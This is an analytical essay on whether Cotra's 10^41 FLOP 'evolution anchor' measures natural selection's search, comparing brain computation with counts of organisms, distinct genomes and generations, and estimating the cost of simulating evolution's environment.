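# Measuring evolution's search: brain computation versus organisms, genomes and generations

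## What the evolution anchor counts and what the objection says

Over several hundred million years, natural selection turned simple nets of nerve cells into the human brain. Some people who forecast the arrival of advanced AI argue that if a blind process could find a human-level mind, engineers should not need much more searching than it did, since they could at worst copy it. This argument requires a way to measure how much searching evolution did. The best-known estimate adds up all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons. An objection to it holds that natural selection searches by trying out genomes over many generations, so we should measure the search by the numbers of genomes and generations rather than the computation in animals' brains.

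### Natural selection as a search

In computer science, a search looks through a large set of candidates for ones that do well on some test. Natural selection has the parts of such a search. Offspring differ from their parents because of mutations (errors in copying DNA) and because sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. Each offspring is a candidate, and its life is a *fitness evaluation*, a single test of how many descendants it leaves in its environment. Genes whose carriers leave more descendants become more common in the next generation, where new variation arises and the cycle repeats.

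A *generation* is one round of reproduction and selection. A large population allows many tests at once, but generations still have to happen in order, because each descends from the one before. The same holds for evolutionary algorithms, computer versions of this loop that vary a set of programs or neural networks, score each one, keep the fitter ones and repeat.

The number of tests depends on whether we count organisms or genomes. A genome is the full set of DNA instructions that an organism carries. When a bacterium divides without a copying error, it becomes two organisms with the same genome. If a million members of such a clone live and die, their fates show precisely how well that genome does, but nothing about any other. In a sexual species, nearly every birth produces a new combination of genes (identical twins are an exception), though most of the new genomes differ only slightly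 from ones already in the population.

Population geneticists also correct the head count for drift, which is random change in gene frequencies. In a small population, for example, a useful variant can vanish because its few carriers happened to drown. The *effective population size* is the size of an idealised population that would show the same drift as the real one. It is usually far smaller than the head count, because real populations occasionally crash and a few parents often produce most of the young.

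A *FLOP*, the unit of computation, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication on a computer chip, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of the FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same information processing. These estimates are rough and usually give only the *order of magnitude*, meaning the nearest factor of ten.

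### Where 10^41 comes from

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the brain-computation estimate as part of a larger forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. A transformative AI is one that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the brain as proof that some amount of "training" yields general intelligence. But the amount of computation that trained the human brain has no single obvious meaning, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out in its summary of her work. Cotra therefore used six meanings, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability.

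| Hypothesis | What the required computation resembles | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to about age 32, scaled up about a thousandfold | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
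| Medium horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans | 10^41 | 10% |

The evolution anchor is the last and largest. Its premise is that human architectures and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and so require nearly as much computation as simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected network of a few dozen nerve cells.

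Cotra got the number by multiplying the time since nervous systems first appeared by the rate at which brains were computing during it. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the split between animals and other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago, and rounded this to 10^16 seconds. She estimated the rate from nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny roundworms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and she took 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between nerve cells), from which she assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, or 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes together.

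She checked this against the other end of the animal kingdom. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms. But humans were scarce or absent for almost all of the period, while tiny animals were probably always about as numerous as now. She concluded that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, in a population of 10^21, and that the total is

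10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

This product is the *neural tally*. Cotra presented it as a rough guess, and she had given the evolution hypothesis less thought than any of the others. Her probability distribution around it spreads over many orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards smaller amounts. She thought the tally might be too low because it leaves out any signalling that came before true neurons, and because simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She thought it might be too high because natural populations are as large as their habitats can feed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and because survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. She left the median at 10^41, partly as a deliberate fudge to let the omissions and the savings offset each other.

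The evolution anchor matters more to the forecast than its 10% weight suggests, because it also works as a ceiling. The weights in the table add up to about 90%, which is Cotra's probability that the anchor's amount of computation, or less, would have been enough with 2020 methods. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or lower. If more computation than the anchor's amount was needed, her model assumed no transformative AI this century. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the anchor as a soft upper bound, most relevant to people who expect AI to take a long time.

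The evolution anchor now matters little for forecasting dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander judged that the median of Cotra's forecast, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible. He traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year but which was nearer 200% according to later data. The choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the model gives almost the same answer with only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days. The failure of the 2050s date does not settle whether 10^41 measures evolution's search.

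### Equal totals, different searches

For any search, natural or engineered, the computation spent on testing candidates obeys an accounting identity:

total computation = number of fitness evaluations × length of each × FLOP/s during it.

The last two factors multiplied together give the *evaluation cost*, the computation that one test of one candidate takes. Cotra used the same form for her neural-network and genome hypotheses. There she multiplied a model's FLOP per second by a "horizon length", roughly how much experience the model must go through before it gets one useful signal about how well it is doing, and then by the number of such stretches. Her genome hypothesis, for instance, has a model running at about 10^16 FLOP/s and horizons of about five years, so its median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP implies some two billion trials. (She took the number of trials from the way data needs grow in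 ordinary neural networks, so they are not rounds of selection.)

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the population alive at one time by the length of the history instead of going through the factors. Suppose *P* animals are alive at any moment, each lives *L* seconds and computes at *f* FLOP/s, and the history lasts *S* seconds. Then *P* × *S* / *L* animals ever live, and each performs *L* × *f* FLOP. Multiplying the two cancels *L* and leaves *P* × *S* × *f*, which is Cotra's formula. If every animal had lived half as long and the population had stayed the same size, twice as many animals would have lived and about twice as many generations would have passed, but the total would still be 10^41 FLOP. Recovering the number of organisms or generations from the total therefore requires lifespans from another source.

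Knowing only how much computation a search uses leaves us knowing very little about the search. Suppose two searches each use 10^30 FLOP. The first tests candidates with brains like a human's, running each at 10^15 FLOP/s for a life of 10^9 seconds, about 32 years. Each evaluation takes 10^24 FLOP, so the search can run a million of them, for example a thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations. The second tests candidates with nervous systems like a nematode's, running each at 10^4 FLOP/s for a life of 10^6 seconds, about twelve days. Each evaluation takes 10^10 FLOP, so the search can run 10^20 of them, enough for a population of a trillion over a hundred million generations. The worm search tests a hundred trillion times as many candidates with the same computation, but it does not necessarily achieve more, because a twelve-day test of a worm's nervous system cannot pick out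 a talent for language.

### The objection

Ahuja and Schmidt list the assumptions behind the evolution anchor. One is that the brain activity of every animal with neurons that has ever lived measures what it took to develop human intelligence. The objection is that this assumption is false.

Selection works through differences in reproduction. Whether an animal's neurons perform 10^10 or 10^24 operations in its life, it contributes only some number of offspring to the next generation. What it learned during its life (its *lifetime learning*) is not written into its genes, and affects the genetic make-up of the population only by changing how many copies of those genes it passes on. Brain computation is therefore part of testing a genome, as digestion and the weather are. An engineer who tries fifty wing shapes in a wind tunnel has tried fifty shapes, however much electricity the tunnel uses.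 By the same reasoning, natural selection has tried as many designs as there were distinct genomes, and has had as many chances to build on earlier results as there were generations.

Cotra's figures show how much the choice of unit can matter. Today's humans perform about 70% as much neural computation, measured in FLOP, as today's nematodes, but there are some 140 billion nematodes for every person. The human share of fitness evaluations is therefore negligible, and it shrinks further because a human generation takes decades.

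Cotra also compared evolution with AlphaStar, a system trained to play the video game StarCraft II. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than the world's animals perform in one second, and Cotra inferred that AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. She offered this as evidence that machine learning compares well with evolution. The comparison assumes that FLOP is a fair measure of both processes. A second of evolution contains a vast amount of neural computation, but no animal lineage gets through a generation in that time. AlphaStar's training, by contrast, had room for a long series of improvements, each building on the last.

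The objection replaces the tally with two numbers, genomes and generations, which are not interchangeable. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman's remark, about evolution on many planets at once, that running many independent computations in parallel and picking one is far less useful than running a single computation for correspondingly longer. The remark applies only partly to a breeding population, because its members compete and, in sexual species, exchange genes, so they are not independent. It still gives a reason to count genomes and generations separately rather than combine them into a single total of organisms.

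Several authors state parts of the argument, but none here puts the whole of it together. The clearest statement of the premise is in a blog post by Meandering Moose, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. Meandering Moose argues that neural computation deserves its special status in a growing child, because each step moves the brain itself towards greater intelligence. In evolution, the post continues, the DNA that specifies the brain is what improves, and an animal's neural computation is no more privileged than the workings of its heart. Cotra accepted something close to this when she motivated her genome hypothesis. She wrote that evolution searched a space of compact genomes that coded for large brains, rather than searching the far larger space of brains directly.

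Counts of organisms are older than the evolution anchor, and an answer to the objection was in print eight years before Cotra's forecast. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) cite Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived in the history of the Earth, which he used to argue that evolution could not have searched the space of genomes by brute force. They then considered using the number of organisms with nervous systems as the number of relevant "experiments" available to evolution, but chose to count neurons instead, because testing candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation.

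Later critics of the anchor have mostly raised other objections. Ahuja and Schmidt compiled a non-exhaustive list of the criticisms they thought most important. Several concern the computation needed to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. Others concern luck (perhaps evolution rarely produces intelligence, and humans live on a planet where it did), the range of brain designs that evolution explored, possible paradigm changes in AI, and the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms. None of these critics proposes counting organisms or generations, and when they quantify a correction, they nearly always give a different number of FLOP.

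### How much search, and at what price

The objection can conflate two questions. The first is how much searching natural selection did in the past, and genomes and generations are natural units for answering it. The second is what it would take to repeat the search on computers. This is an engineering question, and the answer has to be in FLOP because the engineers would be paying for computation. Ahuja and Schmidt draw a similar distinction between what it actually took evolution to develop human-level intelligence and what it would take people to get there by an evolution-like route with modern technology. They add that the criticisms they reviewed do not make this distinction explicit.

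Meandering Moose's *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* starts from the premise that DNA is what evolves, but it doesn't count DNA sequences. It argues that if neurons are not special, all the physical activity of organisms and their surroundings must count, and it proposes simulating evolution atom by atom. At one operation per atom per second, its factors multiply to 10^60 FLOP (the post prints 10^70, apparently a slip). That may be a fair estimate of the computation needed for one extremely faithful simulation of evolutionary history. It is a worse measure of how much evolution searched than the count of neural computation, because neither the atoms in a worm's gut nor its synapses are candidates being tested, and there are far more atoms.

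The distinction also limits what the objection can establish. Even if 10^41 does not measure evolution's search effort, someone who wants to repeat the search still has to run every evaluation, and evaluating something with a brain presumably means running the brain for at least part of a life. Cotra needed an estimate of how much computation that would take, and the count of brain computation may be a reasonable one.

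The identity implies that 10^41 is a reasonable estimate of the computation a rerun of evolution would need only if the rerun takes about as many evaluations as nature used, each about as long and with about as much neural computation, and everything outside the brains adds almost no computation. If engineers can tell a good candidate from a bad one in a minute instead of a lifetime, the total falls by orders of magnitude while the number of genomes tested stays the same. If the candidates need a rich simulated world to grow up in, the total may rise, again without changing the amount of searching. So the objection alone doesn't establish whether 10^41 is too high or too low, because that depends on how many evaluations the job requires and how little computation each can use, and the neural tally doesn't measure either.

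## The same history counted in computation, organisms, genomes and generations

A total of 10^41 FLOP is consistent with many different numbers of animals, distinct genomes and generations. Some of these quantities have published estimates, and the others can be calculated from Cotra's inputs to within a few orders of magnitude. Which organisms did most of evolution's searching depends on which quantity one counts.

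### Creatures and cells

In his 2004 book *What is Thought?*, the physicist Eric Baum estimates "very roughly" that evolution went through 10^35 different creatures on the way to human beings. The passage, as quoted by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, gives no calculation. Shulman and Bostrom cite the same book for a range of 10^30 to 10^40, which has 10^35 as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

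Baum used the figure of 10^35 creatures to compare evolution with brute-force search. Each extra bit in a program doubles the number of programs to try, and 10^35 is only about 2^116, so that many trials could test every program only up to a length of about 116 bits. Baum put the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits. He then imagined a cleverer algorithm that finds the best program of *n* bits after looking at only *n*^4 candidates. For 80 million bits it would need about 10^32 candidates, fewer than the 10^35 creatures. Brute force would be infeasible anywhere in the range of creature counts that Shulman and Bostrom cite, but the low end of that range is also too small for the cleverer algorithm.

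In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, Crockford describes a later estimate that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived. He and his colleagues started from primary production, the uptake of inorganic carbon by plants and microbes that build organic molecules from it. Geologists can estimate past production from oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits, among other clues. The researchers' total since the origin of life is about 10^20 tons of carbon, compared with about 2 × 10^11 tons a year now. They calculated the ratio of cells to production today, when about 10^30 cells are alive, and applied it to the past. Single-celled microbes are so numerous that the body cells of animals and plants hardly affect the result.

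A second estimate gives a similar total. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998), in *Prokaryotes*, estimated that the world's prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus) produce 1.7 × 10^30 new cells a year. At that rate, they would have produced about 6 × 10^39 cells over 3.8 billion years, the minimum age that Crockford gives for the first cells. Both estimates extrapolate from today's microbes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

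Whitman and colleagues also show why the number of organisms alive is a poor guide to the number of tests. They multiplied cell densities in samples of seawater, soil and sediment by the size of each habitat, and estimated that 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes are alive. They then estimated how fast the cells could replace themselves with the carbon available. The average turnover time is 6 to 25 days for most microbes in the upper ocean and about two and a half years in soil. Deep underground, where most of the cells are, it is 1,000 to 2,000 years, though Whitman and colleagues doubt that such inactive cells could remain viable. Underground prokaryotes outnumber those in the guts of the world's cattle, sheep, goats and pigs by about a million to one, but the two populations produce similar numbers of new cells each year.

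Errors in the estimated number of living cells can therefore have very little effect on the estimated number of births. *Size and Carbon Content of Sub-seafloor Microbial Cells at Landsort Deep* reports that Kallmeyer and colleagues later cut the estimate for cells under the sea floor to 2.9 × 10^29, about a twelfth of the earlier figure. This revision lowers the estimated total of living prokaryotes by more than half but barely changes the number born each year, because underground cells of every kind account for only about 0.2% of births.

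Shulman and Bostrom list the prokaryote figure above, 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans. These are populations alive at one time, so they need the same correction before they can serve as counts of experiments. If insects have existed for 400 million years, always in today's numbers and with one generation a year, about 4 × 10^27 of them have lived.

### DNA as computation

In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) treated all life as a supercomputer, with DNA as its memory and transcription (the copying of DNA into RNA) as its processing. For prokaryotes, they multiplied 5 × 10^30 cells by an average genome of 3.2 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. For plants and most other groups, they worked from total mass. They estimated that plants hold about twice as much DNA as prokaryotes, because plant genomes are nearly 2,000 times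 as long on average. Their total for all life was (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10^37 base pairs, with less than 1% in animals.

The enzyme that transcribes DNA moves along it at roughly 30 bases a second. Landenmark and colleagues calculated that if all the DNA on Earth were being transcribed at once at this rate, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 nucleotide operations per second. They present this as a potential rate, since nobody knows what share of DNA is active at a given moment. Even in growing *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, only about a quarter of the genes are active.

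The real rate must be far lower, because counting 30 operations a second for every base pair assumes that a separate enzyme is working on each one. Energy also limits the rate. *Life's Energy and Information* reports Gorshkov's estimate of 10^35 bits per second, which assumes that living things compute at about the best efficiency physics allows, 10^-21 joules per bit, and that photosynthesis supplies the energy. If a nucleotide operation uses at least as much energy as a bit, 10^39 of them per second would take at least ten thousand times the energy that photosynthesis provides.

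Even 10^35 a second is ten billion times the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigned to all the brains alive at one time. Counting the work of other cells as well as neurons could therefore give a vastly larger total for biological computation. Neither total measures search. A cell transcribes the same genes over and over to stay alive. Landenmark and colleagues also count identical genomes separately. They considered counting only distinct functional genes, but decided against it because even clones interact separately with their surroundings. That makes sense for describing an ecosystem, but not for counting the designs evolution has tried.

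### The Shulman–Bostrom range

To estimate the number of neurons, Shulman and Bostrom started with the 10^19 insects and gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. They chose this figure to be generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic crustaceans, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any one time.

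The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution would require between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS.

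FLOPS here means FLOP per second, so the range is a speed and cannot be set beside Cotra's total as it stands. They assumed that the run would last one year. A computer that gets through a billion years of neural activity in a year has to work a billion times faster than the brains did, so its speed must be

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron.

At the high end, a neuron requires 1.2 million × 10,000, or about 10^10 FLOP/s, and the speed is 10^44 FLOP/s, which matches the paper's figure. At the low end, a neuron requires 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 FLOP/s, and the speed is 10^34 FLOP/s. The paper's low figure, 10^31, is a thousand times smaller than its inputs imply. It would be correct if a neuron required a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or if there were only 10^22 neurons, but the paper proposes neither, so the figure is probably a mistake.

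A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the printed speeds correspond to totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Correcting the low end changes the range to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The total doesn't depend on the choice of one year, because a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed.

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP falls just below the corrected range. She assumed much less computation per neuron than the detailed models would give. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is some 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would have performed about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's figure. Their larger number of neurons accounts for a factor of about 30, and their longer history for the remaining factor of three. The other eight orders of magnitude at the top of their range come entirely from modeling each neuron in more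 detail, which doesn't change the number of animals in the history.

### Splitting 10^41 into lives

Dividing the neural tally into lives takes an assumed lifespan. With an average life of twelve days (10^6 seconds), Cotra's 10^21 animals and 10^16 seconds give

10^21 × 10^16 ÷ 10^6 = 10^31 lives, at 10^4 × 10^6 = 10^10 FLOP each.

If an average life lasts about a day (10^5 seconds), there are 10^32 lives at 10^9 FLOP each. If it lasts about four months (10^7 seconds), there are 10^30 lives at 10^11 FLOP each. The average includes animals that die as eggs or larvae, which are the great majority in most small species, and this is a reason to favour the shorter life and the larger count. A larva that starves on its first day has used almost no neural computation, but it still counts as a complete, failed test of its genome.

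Humans account for about one part in a million of all the neural computation in history, and one part in 10^20 of all lives. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at fewer than 10^7. If roughly 10^7 people were alive at a time, each living about 30 years, then 10^11 humans would have lived over the species' 300,000 years. The larger populations since farming began do not change the order of magnitude. At 10^24 FLOP per life, these humans performed 10^35 FLOP in total.

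Nearly all of the 10^31 animals in Cotra's population belonged to side branches that left no genes in us. If our ancestral species had a billion members in each generation, and the line went through a billion generations, our own ancestry contains 10^18 tests of a genome. With ten trillion members per generation, it contains 10^22. These population sizes are guesses, but no plausible guess brings the figure close to 10^31. Someone who thinks many animal lineages could have produced a human-level mind should count all of them as parallel attempts. If the side branches mattered mainly as competitors, predators and food, they were part of the environment in which our ancestors' genomes were tested, and the smaller count is better.

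### How many lives tried a new genome

Mutation alone makes new genomes common among the offspring of large animals and rare among those of bacteria. If offspring carry *U* new mutations on average, and the mutations occur independently, the share of offspring with at least one is 1 − e^(−*U*).

Whitman and colleagues use a rate of 4 × 10^-7 mutations per gene each time a prokaryote copies its DNA. The average prokaryotic genome of 3.2 million base pairs has room for about 3,200 genes of a thousand base pairs each. Multiplying the two gives the average number of new mutations per cell, *U* ≈ 0.0013, so only about one new cell in 800 has a new mutation. In *C. elegans*, *U* is somewhere between 0.1 and 1, and between a tenth and two-thirds of the worms carry a new mutation. Nearly every human child carries new mutations, typically several dozen.

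Sexual reproduction raises the share of worms born with a new genome. The effect is small in *C. elegans*, because most individuals are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves. After many generations of this, the two copies of each gene are nearly identical, so shuffling them produces little that is new. Many other nematodes have males and females, and almost every birth is a new combination. Between a tenth and all of the nematode-like animals that have lived therefore had a new genome.

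At today's rate of production, 600 million years would yield about 10^39 prokaryotic cells. One in 800 of them, or some 10^36, would differ from their parents. (Prokaryotes also pick up genes from one another, which adds to this.) But the same mutation can arise in many different cells, so 10^36 is an upper limit on the number of distinct genomes, and the true number could be much smaller. For example, a genome of 3.2 million base pairs has only about 10^7 single-letter variants, since each letter can change into three others. A clone that grows to 10^12 cells produces about 10^9 mutants, so each of these variants arises over a hundred times on average.

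Repeated tries still have some value, because a large enough population also produces rare combinations of mutations. Whitman and colleagues calculate that, for a gene shared by the non-photosynthetic microbes of the upper ocean, a cell with four simultaneous mutations in that gene should appear every 0.4 hours. Nematode-like animals have about 3 × 10^22 births a year on Cotra's numbers, so at the same mutation rate per gene, such an event would take about 1,200 years. The microbes' advantage comes entirely from their number of births, not from brain computation.

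### Generations

The number of generations between the first neurons and a person alive today is the time elapsed divided by the average generation time along that line of descent. Biologists cannot observe how quickly extinct ancestors bred, so the estimate depends on assumptions about which living animals resemble them. Suppose that for the first 100 million of the 600 million years our ancestors were small sea animals with generation times of twelve days to a year, and that for the other 500 million they were vertebrates with generation times of one to five years. The first period contributes between 10^8 and 3 × 10^9 generations and the second between 10^8 and 5 × 10^8. The total is between 2 × 10^8 and about 4 × 10^9.

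Most of the uncertainty in the number of generations comes from the oldest and least known ancestors. A lineage with twelve-day generations passes through about as many in ten million years as a lineage with yearly generations does in 300 million. The six million years in which the large human brain evolved add almost nothing to the total, only 240,000 generations at 25 years each.

Prokaryotes do not always go through more generations than animals. Whitman and colleagues give a turnover time of a day and a half for the ocean's photosynthetic microbes, or about 10^11 generations in 600 million years, and 900 days for soil microbes, or about 2 × 10^8 generations. A soil nematode with a twelve-day life cycle goes through about 75 generations in the time the average soil microbe takes for one, though soil microbes outnumber all the world's nematodes by more than ten million to one.

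### The ranking in each unit

The table applies each unit to the 600 million years since the first neurons, except in the human column, which covers only our species. Cotra's 10^16 seconds is closer to 300 million years, but a factor of two makes no difference at this precision. The nematode column uses nematodes to represent tiny animals in general, as Cotra does. The figures for people alive today are based on a population of eight billion, while she used seven billion.

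| What one counts | Prokaryotes | Nematodes | Humans | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals alive today | 10^30 to 6 × 10^30 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 8 × 10^9 | Prokaryotes |
| Neural computation today | None | 10^25 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s | Nematodes, narrowly |
| Neural computation over the period | None | 10^41 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | Nematodes |
| Neural computation per life | None | 10^9 to 10^11 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Humans |
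| Lives | About 10^39 | 10^30 to 10^32 | 10^11 | Prokaryotes |
| Lives with a genome unlike the parents' | Up to 10^36 | 10^29 to 10^32 | 10^11 | Probably prokaryotes |
| Generations in one line of descent | 4 × 10^5 (underground) to 10^11 (surface ocean) | 10^9 to 10^11 | 10^4 | Prokaryotes or nematodes, depending on habitat |

Humans come first only in computation per life. In the neural tally, one human life counts as much as 10^14 nematode lives, and a prokaryote's life counts as zero. A tally of lives counts all three equally. Counting new mutations instead of new genomes would favour humans, who have dozens per birth, but it would narrow their gap with nematodes by less than two orders of magnitude out of about twenty.

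Whether prokaryotes belong in the comparison depends on what an engineer would have to rediscover. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an AI builder doesn't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, though much of evolution's selection may have gone into them. If all the insights that matter are in the structure of nervous systems, the count can start with the first neurons and leave out the microbes. Baum thought that some of what matters came earlier. On his account, as Palermo relates it, evolution learned to search better over time: sex sped up its learning, and genetic switches such as the Hox genes, which control the layout of the body, let it rearrange whole body parts instead of single letters of DNA. He stresses that evolution worked for billions of years before it had such switches. An engineer who can write down an equally good way of encoding candidates doesn't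 have to repeat that earlier search, but one who has to evolve the encoding as well would have to count at least some of the 10^39 to 10^40 cells.

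## The argument for counting brain computation

Shulman and Bostrom considered counting organisms but chose to count neurons. They were assessing the claim that engineers will soon be able to evolve human-level intelligence on fast computers, so they needed to know how much computing power would match the optimisation natural selection did in our past.

The argument starts from the fitness function, the procedure that scores each variant in an evolutionary algorithm. Scoring variants typically takes most of the computation, since making one only requires copying a genome and changing a few entries. A fitness function for intelligence has to measure how well the resulting brain thinks, which it can't do by reading the genome. It would plausibly have to simulate the brain's development, learning and cognition. Most of the computation would then go into running neurons, so an engineer should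 count how many neurons there were and how long they ran. The number of animals is a poor guide to this, because a million fruit flies have about as many neurons as one person.

### The price of a test

If these premises hold, neural computation is a good measure of the computation needed to repeat evolution's tests, but not necessarily of how much evolution searched.

Shulman and Bostrom list some ways to estimate the power of evolution's search: the number of generations and the population sizes it had available, mathematical models of evolutionary "speed limits", and genetic measurements of past rates of change. None of these involves brain computation. Shulman and Bostrom bring in neurons only later, when they consider how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution.

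Even as an estimate of the computation engineers would need, the count of brain computation assumes that they would simulate each brain throughout its natural life. Shulman and Bostrom think that an adequate test could take far fewer operations. They point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as theorem proving or simple game tournaments. An engineer who wants abstract reasoning could test for it directly, without simulating years of foraging to find out which candidates reason well.

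How short a test can be depends on how much of intelligence has to be learned. Neither a newborn human nor a newborn chimpanzee can do algebra. If the important difference between two genomes appears only after years of experience, a short test will miss it, and the engineer has to spend computation on the learning too. If early signs predict later ability, the engineer can leave most of the lifetime out of the test.

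Shulman and Bostrom also list ways in which natural selection wastes tests. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations. Much of its power goes into traits such as resistance to parasites. In very dangerous environments, animals die before they can benefit from a better ability to learn. Engineers could avoid much of this waste and so need fewer evaluations, even if each one still required simulating a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

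### From genome to brain

Shulman and Bostrom list brain development among the things to simulate, but their neuron count omits most of it. A brain develops as cells divide, move and connect under the control of genes, and much of this happens before there are any working neurons to count.

A rough calculation for *C. elegans* supports Cotra's concession that the earliest animals' DNA might take more computation to simulate than their nerve cells. The worm has about a thousand body cells. If a thousand enzymes in each cell are copying DNA into RNA at 30 bases a second, the worm performs 3 × 10^7 copying operations per second. This is 3,000 times the 10^4 FLOP/s that Cotra assigned to its neurons. The number of enzymes is an assumption, but it would have to be more than 3,000 times too high for the neurons to require more computation.

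Engineers can avoid this computation by using a simpler rule for turning a genome into a network, such as one gene for each connection. But the search then covers a different set of designs, so the number of evaluations evolution needed may no longer be a good guide to how many the engineers would need.

### The world around the brain

A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, which depends on its surroundings. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere argues that a rerun of evolution would therefore have to compute the environment as well as the brains. Training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, required simulating the board as well as running the network. The board takes almost no computation to simulate, but a planet might take a great deal.

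Sempere did not estimate the size of the error, but gave two examples to show how widely it could vary. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while simulating a planet as large as Earth, with a complex atmosphere, might be far beyond existing supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation the hardware for one copy of Minecraft, or for one simulation of the atmosphere, would perform over the whole of evolutionary history. Both totals are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 animals, so we cannot tell from these totals whether the environment would take little computation to simulate.

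One reply to Sempere is to start instead with a fixed amount of computation for the environment and work out how detailed a simulation it would allow. If the brains take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would add only 40%, which is negligible in an estimate this rough. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP per simulated second, and a square ten metres on a side would get nearly 10^12, roughly the power of a good graphics card. This looks like enough for a detailed simulation of the physics, although animals and objects would cross between squares, and keeping neighbouring squares consistent would take extra computation.

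The answer changes if every small animal needs detailed surroundings of its own. With 10^21 nematodes spread over the planet, each of these squares holds 200 million of them, and the budget is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If each worm instead got 10^11 FLOP/s, about a fifth of what Minecraft needs, the environment would take ten million times as much computation as the brains. Ten billion human-sized creatures, by contrast, could each have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s within the original budget.

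| What the simulation includes besides brains | Computation over the history | Multiple of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Negligible |
| One simulation of the atmosphere | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | Negligible |
| Nearly 10^12 FLOP/s for every 100 square metres of Earth | 4 × 10^40 FLOP | 0.4 |
| 10^11 FLOP/s for every nematode-sized animal | 10^48 FLOP | 10^7 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 FLOP | 10^19 |

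Ahuja and Schmidt also describe an estimate by Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. He divided the planet's energy budget by the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, then reduced the result to account for inefficiency and for energy that plays no part in evolution. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt object that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how much energy a simulation of Earth would need.

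They had hoped to improve on Sempere's figures by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about twenty hours. They also saw a problem in principle with shrinking the world and its population until they can be simulated. Doing so means giving up the anchor, because the estimate then rests on speculation about what evolution might have produced with less.

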